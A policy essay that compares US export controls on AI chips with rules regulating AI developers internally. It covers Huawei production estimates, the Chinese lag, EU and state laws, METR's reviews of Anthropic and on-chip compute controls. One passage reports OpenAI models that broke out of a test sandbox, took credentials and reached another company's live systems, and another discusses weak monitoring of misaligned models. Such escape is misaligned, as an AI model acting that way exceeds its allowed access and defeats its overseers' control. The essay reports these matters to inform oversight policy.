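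The 572,000 comes from the market research firm IDC. It counts chips shipped in China, so a slow chip counts as much as a fast one (Baptista and Pan, *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*). Feith's figures measure performance and are projections from October 2025, taken from the Institute for Progress (IFP) report *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). The low figure for Huawei came from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which expected manufacturing bottlenecks to cut production, and the high one came from Bloomberg. For the American total, IFP assumed that the stock of Nvidia chips would grow 2.3-fold in 2026, then scaled up Nvidia's output to include the other American designers.

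In a newer estimate, published in September 2026, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the combined performance of 880,000 H100s, or about 0.59 of an H100 each. The table uses that average to convert IDC's count. It also uses IFP's ratio of 3.8 H100s to one B300.

| | Chips | H100-equivalents | B300-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, 2026 (IFP projection) | not given | 235,000 to 606,000 | 62,000 to 160,000 |
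| Huawei, first half of 2026 (IDC count) | 572,000 | about 336,000 | about 89,000 |
| Huawei, 2026 (Epoch AI) | 1.5 million | 880,000 | about 232,000 |
| Nvidia, 2026 (Epoch AI) | 5.9 million | 23 million | about 6.1 million |
| All US firms, 2026 (IFP projection) | not given | 26.1 million | 6.89 million |

Measured by performance, Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's alone, because Nvidia produces about four times as many chips and each does nearly seven times as much arithmetic. The gap looks smaller when only chips are counted. Doubling IDC's count to cover a full year puts Huawei's output at a sixth of the American firms' 6.89 million chips.

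The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's output most. Of the 1.5 million chips, Epoch AI expects half to use a slower kind of memory, because China can make plenty of it. Another 430,000 would use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled before the December 2024 control or smuggled in 2025. Only about 240,000 would use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

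Comparing chips by arithmetic speed alone exaggerates Huawei's weakness at running models, which also depends on memory bandwidth. Huawei's new Ascend 950DT has half the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B300. If it also sells for half the price, as Epoch AI assumes, the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar.

Forecasts of Huawei's chip production have been both too low and too high. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* reports a Commerce Department estimate of only 200,000 chips for 2025, but IDC counted about 812,000, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is also well above IFP's highest projection. But RealClearMarkets' *The Soaring Cost of America's Failed Export Strategy* (2025), an opinion article against the controls, cited an expectation that Huawei would make 5 million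 chips a year by 2026, more than three times Epoch AI's estimate.

### What a gap of three months can prove

In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly released closed models. In October Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. Both estimates are reasonable measures of China's position because the best open models are Chinese, but they leave out the stronger models that American developers have not released.

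A three-month lag also means a larger gap in ability when the field speeds up, because the leaders make more progress in those three months.

To know what the controls achieved, one would have to estimate how large the gap between American and Chinese AI would be without them. A small gap might mean that the controls have failed, or that China would otherwise be level or ahead. A large gap might exist because American companies spend so much more.

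*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an IFP estimate that a sixteenfold advantage in training compute would give the United States a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation of American models cuts this to about 6.5 months. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so if each counts equally, each adds about 3.25 months to the lead before distillation.

Suppose there had been no controls and both countries could buy the same chips. Heffernan cites a forecast that the largest American technology companies would invest $764 billion in 2026 and their Chinese counterparts $102 billion. If computing power were proportional to spending, the American companies would have 7.5 times as much as the Chinese ones. That would give them a lead of about 9.5 months, or a little under five after accounting for distillation, so the controls would have added less than two months. But Chinese companies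 might have spent more if they could have bought better chips. If they had spent twice as much, the lead would have been only about three months, and the controls would have more than doubled it.

A serious estimate would also have to consider how many chips Beijing would have let companies import, and whether Chinese researchers would have worked as hard on methods that need fewer chips with plenty of chips available. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which the 2022 test allowed, so the model's success in December 2024 was better evidence against that test than against the stricter one that replaced it.

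### Shortages and rationing

Chinese developers often say they lack chips. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In May 2025 Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, called the shortage of chips and computing resources the most severe problem. According to Business Today's *Stretched thin* (2026), Justin Lin, the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that a Chinese company had less than a 20 percent chance of overtaking the American leaders through a fundamental breakthrough within three to five years.

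The executives have something to gain from making these statements. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) mentions an analyst's suggestion that they were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia chips. A chip shortage is also a convenient excuse for a company whose models are behind.

The companies' actions are more convincing, because a company that was only pretending to be short of chips would be unlikely to turn away paying customers. Caixin Global's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) reports that in January Zhipu cut sales of its coding subscription to a fifth of their earlier level. It then raised prices, and in April it gave refunds. ByteDance switched off a phone feature of its Doubao assistant over the Spring Festival to save chips. DeepSeek's service went down for nearly 12 hours in late March.

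But the controls did not cause all of the shortage. According to CNAS (2026), chip production is limiting the whole industry in 2026, and American cloud companies have backlogs too. China's disadvantage is mainly one of scale. Huawei's data center complex in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest by AI computing capacity. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that it has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

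The shortage limits Chinese companies' ability to serve users more than it limits the use of their models. Anyone with American chips can run an open-weight model, and Heffernan notes that Chinese models are often among the most used on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many developers. Moonshot can therefore gain users abroad that it doesn't have the chips to serve, though it may earn nothing from them.

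### Lost sales, research and compliance

Jensen Huang has estimated that Nvidia lost a Chinese market worth $50 billion a year, and in December 2026 he gave Congress a figure of $100 billion. Before the controls, China provided about 26 percent of Nvidia's revenue. If Nvidia would have spent a tenth of an extra $50 billion a year on research, the controls reduced its research spending by $5 billion a year, and that research might have improved its chips for everyone.

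This assumes that Nvidia could have made the extra chips. When its suppliers are working at full capacity, a chip it can't sell to Alibaba frees capacity to make one it can sell to Microsoft, so its loss is much smaller than the lost Chinese sales. Selling to China can also reduce the world's total computing power. The silicon for two H200s would make roughly one B300, which is 70 percent more powerful than the pair. IFP concludes that when supply is this tight, the United States loses more computing power than China gains from each H200 exported. The argument doesn't apply to chips that already exist. In a separate analysis, IFP found only weak public evidence that exporting existing stocks of H200s would take supply from American customers.

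Companies with spare capacity or close competitors lose more. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated in a 2024 paper that American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls lost about $130 billion in market value in total. The suppliers sold less to China and did not make up for it by finding new customers elsewhere. The study covers many technologies, so it doesn't show what the AI chip rules cost, but a maker of etching tools probably resembles the companies in it more than Nvidia does.

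Compliance costs weigh more heavily on small data center operators than on Nvidia, though Nvidia's engineers also spent time redesigning chips for China.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Chinese companies shipped 41 percent of the AI chips sold in China in 2025. Their share was below 10 percent in 2020, while Nvidia's once exceeded 95 percent, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that demand had pushed up the price of Huawei's Ascend 950PR by about 20 percent. Critics say Washington has given Huawei a protected market and the money to improve its chips.

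Supporters reply that China was already pursuing self-sufficiency. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, cites the Made in China 2025 plan as evidence. Feith adds that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls.

Both sides are partly right. For years Beijing's plan did little to stop Chinese internet companies from buying Nvidia chips. The controls gave them a reason to switch, but also made it much harder for Huawei to supply them, by restricting lithography machines and memory. Roughly speaking, Huawei in 2026 has eager customers but cannot make enough chips for them.

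The 41 percent figure also overstates how self-sufficient China was. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Epoch AI. IDC counts such a chip as Chinese because Huawei sells it.

Market share figures are also doubtful because sources conflict. IDC reports that Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips in China in the first half of 2026, or 34 percent of the market, whereas Huang has put the company's share at zero. IDC did not say which products it counted or whether it included smuggled chips.

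The controls may help Huawei most with software. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, with Huawei's engineers on site, but had to go back to Nvidia. Each attempt still shows Huawei what to fix, and DeepSeek has since given Huawei early access to a new model so that Huawei could prepare its chips. Nvidia built much of its software advantage by working with demanding customers in this way. Epoch AI thinks the same process could work for Huawei but has barely begun, and Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

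The long-term risk depends more on China's chipmaking equipment than on its chips. American Affairs (2026) argues that Chinese equipment makers are rising and could have a dramatic effect by the end of the decade. Epoch AI expects China to have no advanced lithography machines of its own until after 2030. If Epoch AI is right, the controls will have made Nvidia lose China as a customer years before they lead to a competitor that is Nvidia's equal.

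### The satellite precedent

Critics of export controls often cite what happened to American satellite makers. In 1998, after two American companies helped Chinese engineers investigate failed rocket launches, Congress moved commercial communications satellites onto the State Department's munitions list. From 1999, American companies needed a munitions license to sell a satellite, or many of its parts, to almost any country, including NATO allies. Their share of the world's satellite manufacturing revenue fell from around 60 percent in the late 1990s to around 40 percent in the mid-2000s.

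A European manufacturer, now called Thales Alenia Space, sold satellites that it described as free of controlled American parts, and China launched several of them. In a 2007 US government survey, American space companies blamed the export rules for more than $2 billion in lost foreign sales over four years. Congress allowed the president to relax the rules in 2013, and most commercial satellites left the munitions list the next year, but they still could not be sold to China.

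The controls were only one cause. The telecommunications crash of the early 2000s cut orders for satellites, and European companies had been improving anyway. Designing out American technology was also harder than the marketing suggested. Thales Alenia gave up its product line meant to avoid controlled American parts after an American supplier turned out to have sold it such parts without licenses.

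The comparison with satellites is weak for Nvidia's chips. A European company could build a satellite about as good as an American one, so customers who disliked the American paperwork could buy from Europe instead. Huawei can't yet supply all of its customers in China, let alone replace Nvidia in Europe or the Gulf. The satellite rules also burdened sales to allies, where American manufacturers lost many of their customers, while the chip rules of 2022 and 2023 left sales to allies mostly unrestricted.

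The precedent fits the controls on chipmaking tools better, because those tools have Japanese and Dutch suppliers. It also fits the AI Diffusion Rule and, to a lesser degree, the November 2026 rule on rentals, since both burden buyers in friendly countries.

### Tighten, manage or lift?

The argument for strict controls rests on China's limited capacity to make AI chips. IFP estimated that if no American AI chips reached China in 2026, buyers in the United States would acquire 31 times as much new computing power as Chinese companies. If smugglers diverted only 4 percent of American output, the ratio would drop to about 12. Selling China large numbers of half-strength Blackwell chips would bring it below 4. On these figures, the United States gives up most of its advantage by selling China even a modest share of its chips. Feith concludes that looser controls would help China's AI industry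 without stopping it from becoming self-sufficient.

But a lead in chips is only useful if it leads to an advantage in something that matters, and so far it has gained the United States only months. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* argues that hardware controls alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be and getting no clear answer. Without a target, supporters of strict controls can treat any gap as a reason to tighten them further. The best argument for a short lead is that a few months could be decisive if AI progress becomes very fast, but the government would then need a plan for using them.

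Managed sales, like those of the H200, are meant to avoid this choice. China gets a limited number of chips that are a generation or two old, its developers keep writing software for Nvidia, and Huawei loses some orders. But Huawei already has more demand than it can meet. If Alibaba buys 75,000 H200s, Huawei can sell other customers the chips Alibaba would have bought, and China ends up with both. Managed sales could still slow the improvement of Huawei's software, which depends on who uses its chips as well as on how many it sells. That would require Beijing's cooperation, however, and Beijing has told companies to use Chinese chips first for inference.

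Huang goes further and says the controls handed the Chinese market to Huawei. He also says it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek optimized its models for Huawei's chips, Feng reports in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang warns Huawei chips for DeepSeek AI models would be*. He thinks China can catch up even with inferior chips because it has abundant energy and many AI researchers. If he is right, the controls deprive American companies of a market and achieve little in return. But lifting them would give Chinese developers the computing power at once, while the promised influence over their software would take years to matter. In IFP's most extreme scenario, China would acquire slightly more new computing power than the United States. Nvidia also couldn't count on keeping its Chinese customers, since Beijing blocked the H20 and then the H200 when Washington was willing to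 allow their sale.

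## How do these controls compare with regulating AI companies from the inside?

Chip controls may keep Chinese developers some months behind, but they don't limit an American company that trains a dangerous model on chips it bought at home. Regulation inside firms is meant to cover that case by setting rules for how a developer tests, secures and uses its own models. In principle, it can apply whether or not the developer sells anything.

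### Duties in Europe, California and New York

| | Who is covered | Main duties | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers that offer models trained with more than 10^25 operations in the EU | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the weights, report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
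| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties starting at $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, send the state summaries of risks from internal use | The state's emergency office collects reports and the attorney general enforces the law | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same large developers | Similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report an incident | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, with enforcement by the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
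| Anthropic's own policy | Anthropic | Publish regular risk reports and seek outside review | Reviewers that Anthropic invites | None |

The AI Office has the strongest powers. It can demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to withdraw it from the European market. The Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a fine of 3 percent of that revenue would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

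California relies more on publicity. Each company writes its own safety framework, and the attorney general can sue if the company breaks it. The state doesn't approve the framework, and no independent auditor has to check it, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi reports that Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticizes Anthropic for writing a separate compliance framework that is weaker than its voluntary policy and has no binding provisions on internal use.

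The state laws may not last. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to discourage state AI rules and seek a federal law that would override them (Morrison Foerster, 2025). A bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would temporarily override some of these rules (Pillsbury, 2026).

### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

The most detailed outside checks so far have been voluntary. Anthropic plans to report on the catastrophic risks of its models every three to six months, and to work toward having outsiders review the reports. It can change this policy at any time, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

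METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the part of the first report, from February 2026, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. After also reading unpublished material, METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) later updated the review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make.

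A review of an AI company's safety claims can turn up information that an export official could not learn from a license application. In October METR reviewed an Anthropic report claiming that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning ones that pursue goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put less weight on the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment. Unpublished examples also suggested to METR that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

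But METR can review only what Anthropic shows it. When Anthropic gave METR employee-level access that month, the security consultant Jacob Krell objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and pointed to the much larger teams that examine big banks (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). METR takes no payment for its reviews, though AI companies give it free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

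Anthropic also removed material from a METR report in November, which found the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the removal made METR's work harder to check, but said the details might help others go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). That worry about publication is reasonable, but it would be a poor reason to keep the details from a government inspector with a legal right to see them.

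### The two approaches on the same tests

A BIS official reviewing an export sees the product, the buyer and the declared use. The AI Office can ask for test results and security plans, which provide much more information about the danger but are harder to judge. Anyone can calculate a chip's TPP from its specifications, but METR's reviewers could give only a best guess even after reading internal documents.

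BIS can affect a developer in Hangzhou that has no American staff or customers, because the developer needs chips from companies that BIS can punish. California has no such power over that developer. The EU can make safety duties a condition of selling in Europe, which may influence a Chinese company with European customers but not a Chinese military laboratory. In the United States, California has more power than BIS over AI companies, because BIS has little say over how an American company uses its own chips.

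Export controls apply before the developer has the chips, when nobody knows what it will build with them. Duties inside the firm can apply during training and use, when there is evidence about the model, but the model may already have done damage.

Chinese buyers may pay twice the normal price for a smuggled chip, and the smugglers risk prison. Understating the size of a training run takes almost no effort at first, because an employee only has to type a smaller number. Keeping the secret is harder, since many engineers know the real figure. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programs and interviews to work well for checking many kinds of claims. California's protection for employees who report dangers may therefore matter more than its $1 million penalty.

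BIS can later grant a license that it wrongly refused, but it can't easily recover chips that it wrongly allowed to be exported. It can also make a large mistake quickly. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply with the June order on its Fable and Mythos models, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The European process is slower and gives the company a chance to respond and to appeal in court, which makes a wrongful shutdown less likely but also makes it harder to shut a model down urgently.

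Export rules can burden people who pose no threat, such as a university renting a few chips or Fable's American users. The duties on leading developers fall directly on only a few companies, so a hospital that uses one of their models doesn't have to write a safety framework. It may still be affected, for example when a stricter filter refuses a legitimate request.

### Case one: a model that never leaves the building

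Suppose an American company trains a model that can break into most computer systems, uses it only for its own research and sells nothing. It bought the chips in the United States, so it needed no license and paid no levy on exports to China. Export law might apply if foreign employees handled the weights, which is probably a release of technology, according to Harvard Law Review. But no entry on the control list has covered weights since the AI Diffusion Rule ended, so BIS would have to send the company an individual letter. The company could ignore the letter if it gave only American citizens access to the weights.

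In July 2026, Anthropic used its most capable model only internally. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test. The company had reduced their safeguards and put them in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models obtained credentials, found an unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the test, and argue that regulators pay too much attention to the terms on which companies release models.

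California's law fits this case best, because large developers must assess the risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. But its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, so the break-in at Hugging Face might not have counted. The EU's duties apply to developers that put a model on the European market. The preamble to the AI Act exempts some purely internal uses, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be covered. A company that offered nothing in Europe would still have a good argument that the duties did not apply.

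### Case two: 700 rented chips

A developer in Hangzhou could rent 700 H100s in Osaka, with a combined TPP of 11.1 million, just under the US threshold, and use them to repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 in about five and a half months. Training V3 took less than a third of the operations in the EU's threshold and 3 percent of those in California's. The developer could therefore train a model as good as V3 without crossing any of the three thresholds, and with 2026 methods it could probably train a much better one.

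The European Commission can classify a smaller model as a systemic risk on other evidence, such as its abilities or number of users, but the classification gives it little power over a developer with no European business. China also regulates its own developers and requires security assessments for many public chatbots. Those rules serve the Chinese government's aims, which include controlling political speech, and the United States can't rely on them.

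Both approaches fail here if the aim is to stop the training run. BIS could lower its threshold to 5 million TPP, or about 315 H100s, but the developer could still split its order among providers. The lower threshold would also mean checking many more harmless customers. A duty on the developer would avoid those extra checks if Japan or China imposed and enforced it.

### Case three: stolen weights

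A license requirement for model weights would make it illegal for hackers to take a leading closed model's stolen weights abroad, but they have already broken the law by then. Regulating the company's own security is more useful against theft because the rules apply before the weights are stolen. The EU requires adequate security for the weights of models with systemic risk, and California requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights.

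Rules for reporting stolen model weights are uneven. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice, which explains how to meet the AI Act's duties, have five days to report a theft. California treats a theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A prompt report could help other companies protect themselves, though it would not recover the weights.

Chip controls become useful again at this point because they limit how many copies a thief can run, even if they can't prevent the first copy. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after a developer has published a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

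### Reports from cloud providers and limits on training

Some proposals combine the two approaches by using chips, or the companies that rent them out, to learn what developers do. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required reports on very large training runs and on computing clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second, which takes about 100,000 H100s. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari thinks it showed that governments can administer such reporting, though nobody tested whether companies would report honestly.

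Reports to a central office could expose a customer that splits its work among several providers, because an official could add up the totals. Ansari also describes a proposal for providers to count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approaches a limit. The providers would not need to read the customer's code or data.

Software can detect AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 percent accuracy on cooperative systems, according to Ansari. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are AI training, and the software misclassifies 5 percent of each kind. It would catch 95 of the training jobs and wrongly flag 495 others, so about five out of six alarms would be false. The results would be worse if customers tried to disguise their training.

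A training-compute threshold for developers, such as the EU's 10^25 operations, has different weaknesses. Ansari lists four ways around one:

- A developer can fine-tune an existing model, often for less than 1 percent of the original computing.
- It can distill a large model into a small one. The large model would cross the threshold, but the developer could keep it private and sell only the small one.
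- It can train a model below the threshold and enlarge it afterward.
- It can let a finished model compute for longer on each question, which improves the answers without any more training.

Regulators can count some of this computing toward the threshold, as California does with later fine-tuning. They can also change the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) points out that the European Commission can do so without a new law. But efficient training makes it more tempting both to raise the threshold to spare ordinary models and to lower it to catch efficient ones, and regulators can't do both. A threshold works better for deciding whom to examine than for deciding which models are dangerous.

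### Rules built into the chip

Ansari's 2026 taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on computing power. Those that governments could use now mostly depend on records and inspections, while those that would work inside the chip generally need years of development.

| Mechanism | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Cloud providers report which chips each customer used, and for how long | Available now |
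| Physical inspection | Inspectors visit data centers and count chips | Available now |
| Metering | The chip counts its own operations | Needs research and development |
| Proof of training | The developer saves the model at intervals, and an inspector reruns parts of the training to see if the results match | Needs research and development |
| Off-switch | The chip stops working unless a regulator renews its permit | Needs research and development |
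| Joint control | A large training run cannot start until several parties approve it cryptographically | Speculative |

One design would put thousands of small security blocks on each chip. Each block would hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes, and would disrupt the chip's calculations when the allowance runs out. To renew the allowance, the regulator would sign a new permit containing a fresh random number from the chip, much as in a location check, and the block would verify the signature with a key built into the silicon.

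The feature would need little extra hardware: ten thousand blocks with 40,000 transistors each would add 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Time is a bigger obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before enough chips had the feature. If work began in January 2027, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about one design for a separate secure processor, which they think engineers could develop and test in under two years and then add to existing chips.

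The owner of a chip can also attack it. Ansari expects ordinary companies to look for flaws in the software, while better-equipped groups might extract secret keys by measuring the chip's power use. A government could compromise the design or the factory to put a hidden weakness in every chip. Ansari therefore recommends making hardware that shows evidence of tampering rather than trying to make tampering impossible. This evidence only helps if inspectors can examine the chips, which smugglers won't allow.

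Foreign governments would worry less about a remote off-switch if several countries had to agree before anyone used it. But any one of those countries could then block its use in an emergency.

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could account for a data center's chip-hours, partly by rerunning samples of the declared work. A center with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirmed 6.9 million, 300,000 would remain unexplained. At that rate, the operator could hide a V3-sized training run, about 2.8 million chip-hours, in a little over nine months. So even 96 percent coverage would leave room for a serious violation, unless the inspectors checked different hours each month and could look back at old records.

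### Did export law become model licensing?

In June 2026 the United States used a rule about transfers to change how a company managed its models. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which called for a voluntary review of new models. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified process to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developers help the government choose. That part of the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

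Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order sets no time limit on the partners' early access and does not say when the public gets the model. It argues that leading developers might welcome this, since they could help decide which of their competitors and customers got the best models. It also notes that the administration would need a statute to make participation compulsory, and the order does not cite one.

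The Commerce Department then turned to export law. The Atlantic Council reports that an unnamed White House official called the June 12 letter to Anthropic "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". To get the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity.

On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got approval for a broad launch by July 8, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The think tank, which is close to the Democratic Party, concludes that the government's review is voluntary in name only. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in June, so the criticism comes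 from both left and right.

The administration reportedly completed the framework in August but did not publish it. In an October article for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent assessments.

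"Licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6. OpenAI delayed the launch at the government's request and went ahead after the government agreed. It is less clear whether a general licensing system exists. The government has openly used compulsion against one developer, and withdrew it after 18 days. Outsiders don't know what would happen to a company that declined a review.

A proper licensing law would give companies more protection than they have now. An applicant would know the standard and the deadline, receive reasons for a refusal and be able to appeal. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review.

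Export law is a weak basis for such a system. It is doubtful that letting someone use a model counts as an export, and Harvard Law Review finds that the alternatives are no better. Sanctions law can reach some cloud services, for example, but Congress exempted "informational materials" from it. Export law works best against American companies with popular paid products, which are also the companies that an ordinary domestic law could reach most easily.

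### Transfers, firms or both?

Controls on AI chips and cloud computing don't require the buyer's cooperation. If the main danger is a rival military with more computing power, better safety reports from Anthropic will not reduce it. Officials also don't have to decide whether a particular model is dangerous, and they can concentrate on a few chipmakers. These advantages shrink as China makes more of its own chips and as useful models need fewer chips.

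One argument for regulating AI companies from the inside is that American companies have most of the leading models, so an accident with one is more likely to happen in California than in Shenzhen. Rules inside the firm can also target the activity that creates the risk. According to thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, wants the government to accredit private organizations that would work inside AI companies and call in enforcers when the companies fell short. Companies would then be legally required to give the kind of access METR now gets by invitation. An obvious objection is that strict rules would slow American companies but not their foreign competitors.

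Export controls can partly answer that objection. Scher and Thiergart suggest that if strong chip controls and very good security for model weights preserved the American lead, the US government could regulate the most advanced AI at home, at least for a time. The chip controls would give domestic regulators some time, and security rules would prevent the theft of models that the chip controls were meant to keep out of reach.

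Combining the two approaches seems better than relying on either alone, but the size of the US lead over China limits what the combination can do. If China is three to seven months behind, a 30-day review of a new model would threaten that lead much less than a year's delay would. Combining the approaches would also concentrate power in the Commerce Department, which already decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China and in June decided who could use Anthropic's models. A company that needs the department's permission for both its hardware and its products would have a strong reason not to challenge it in court, even if the department had exceeded its authority.
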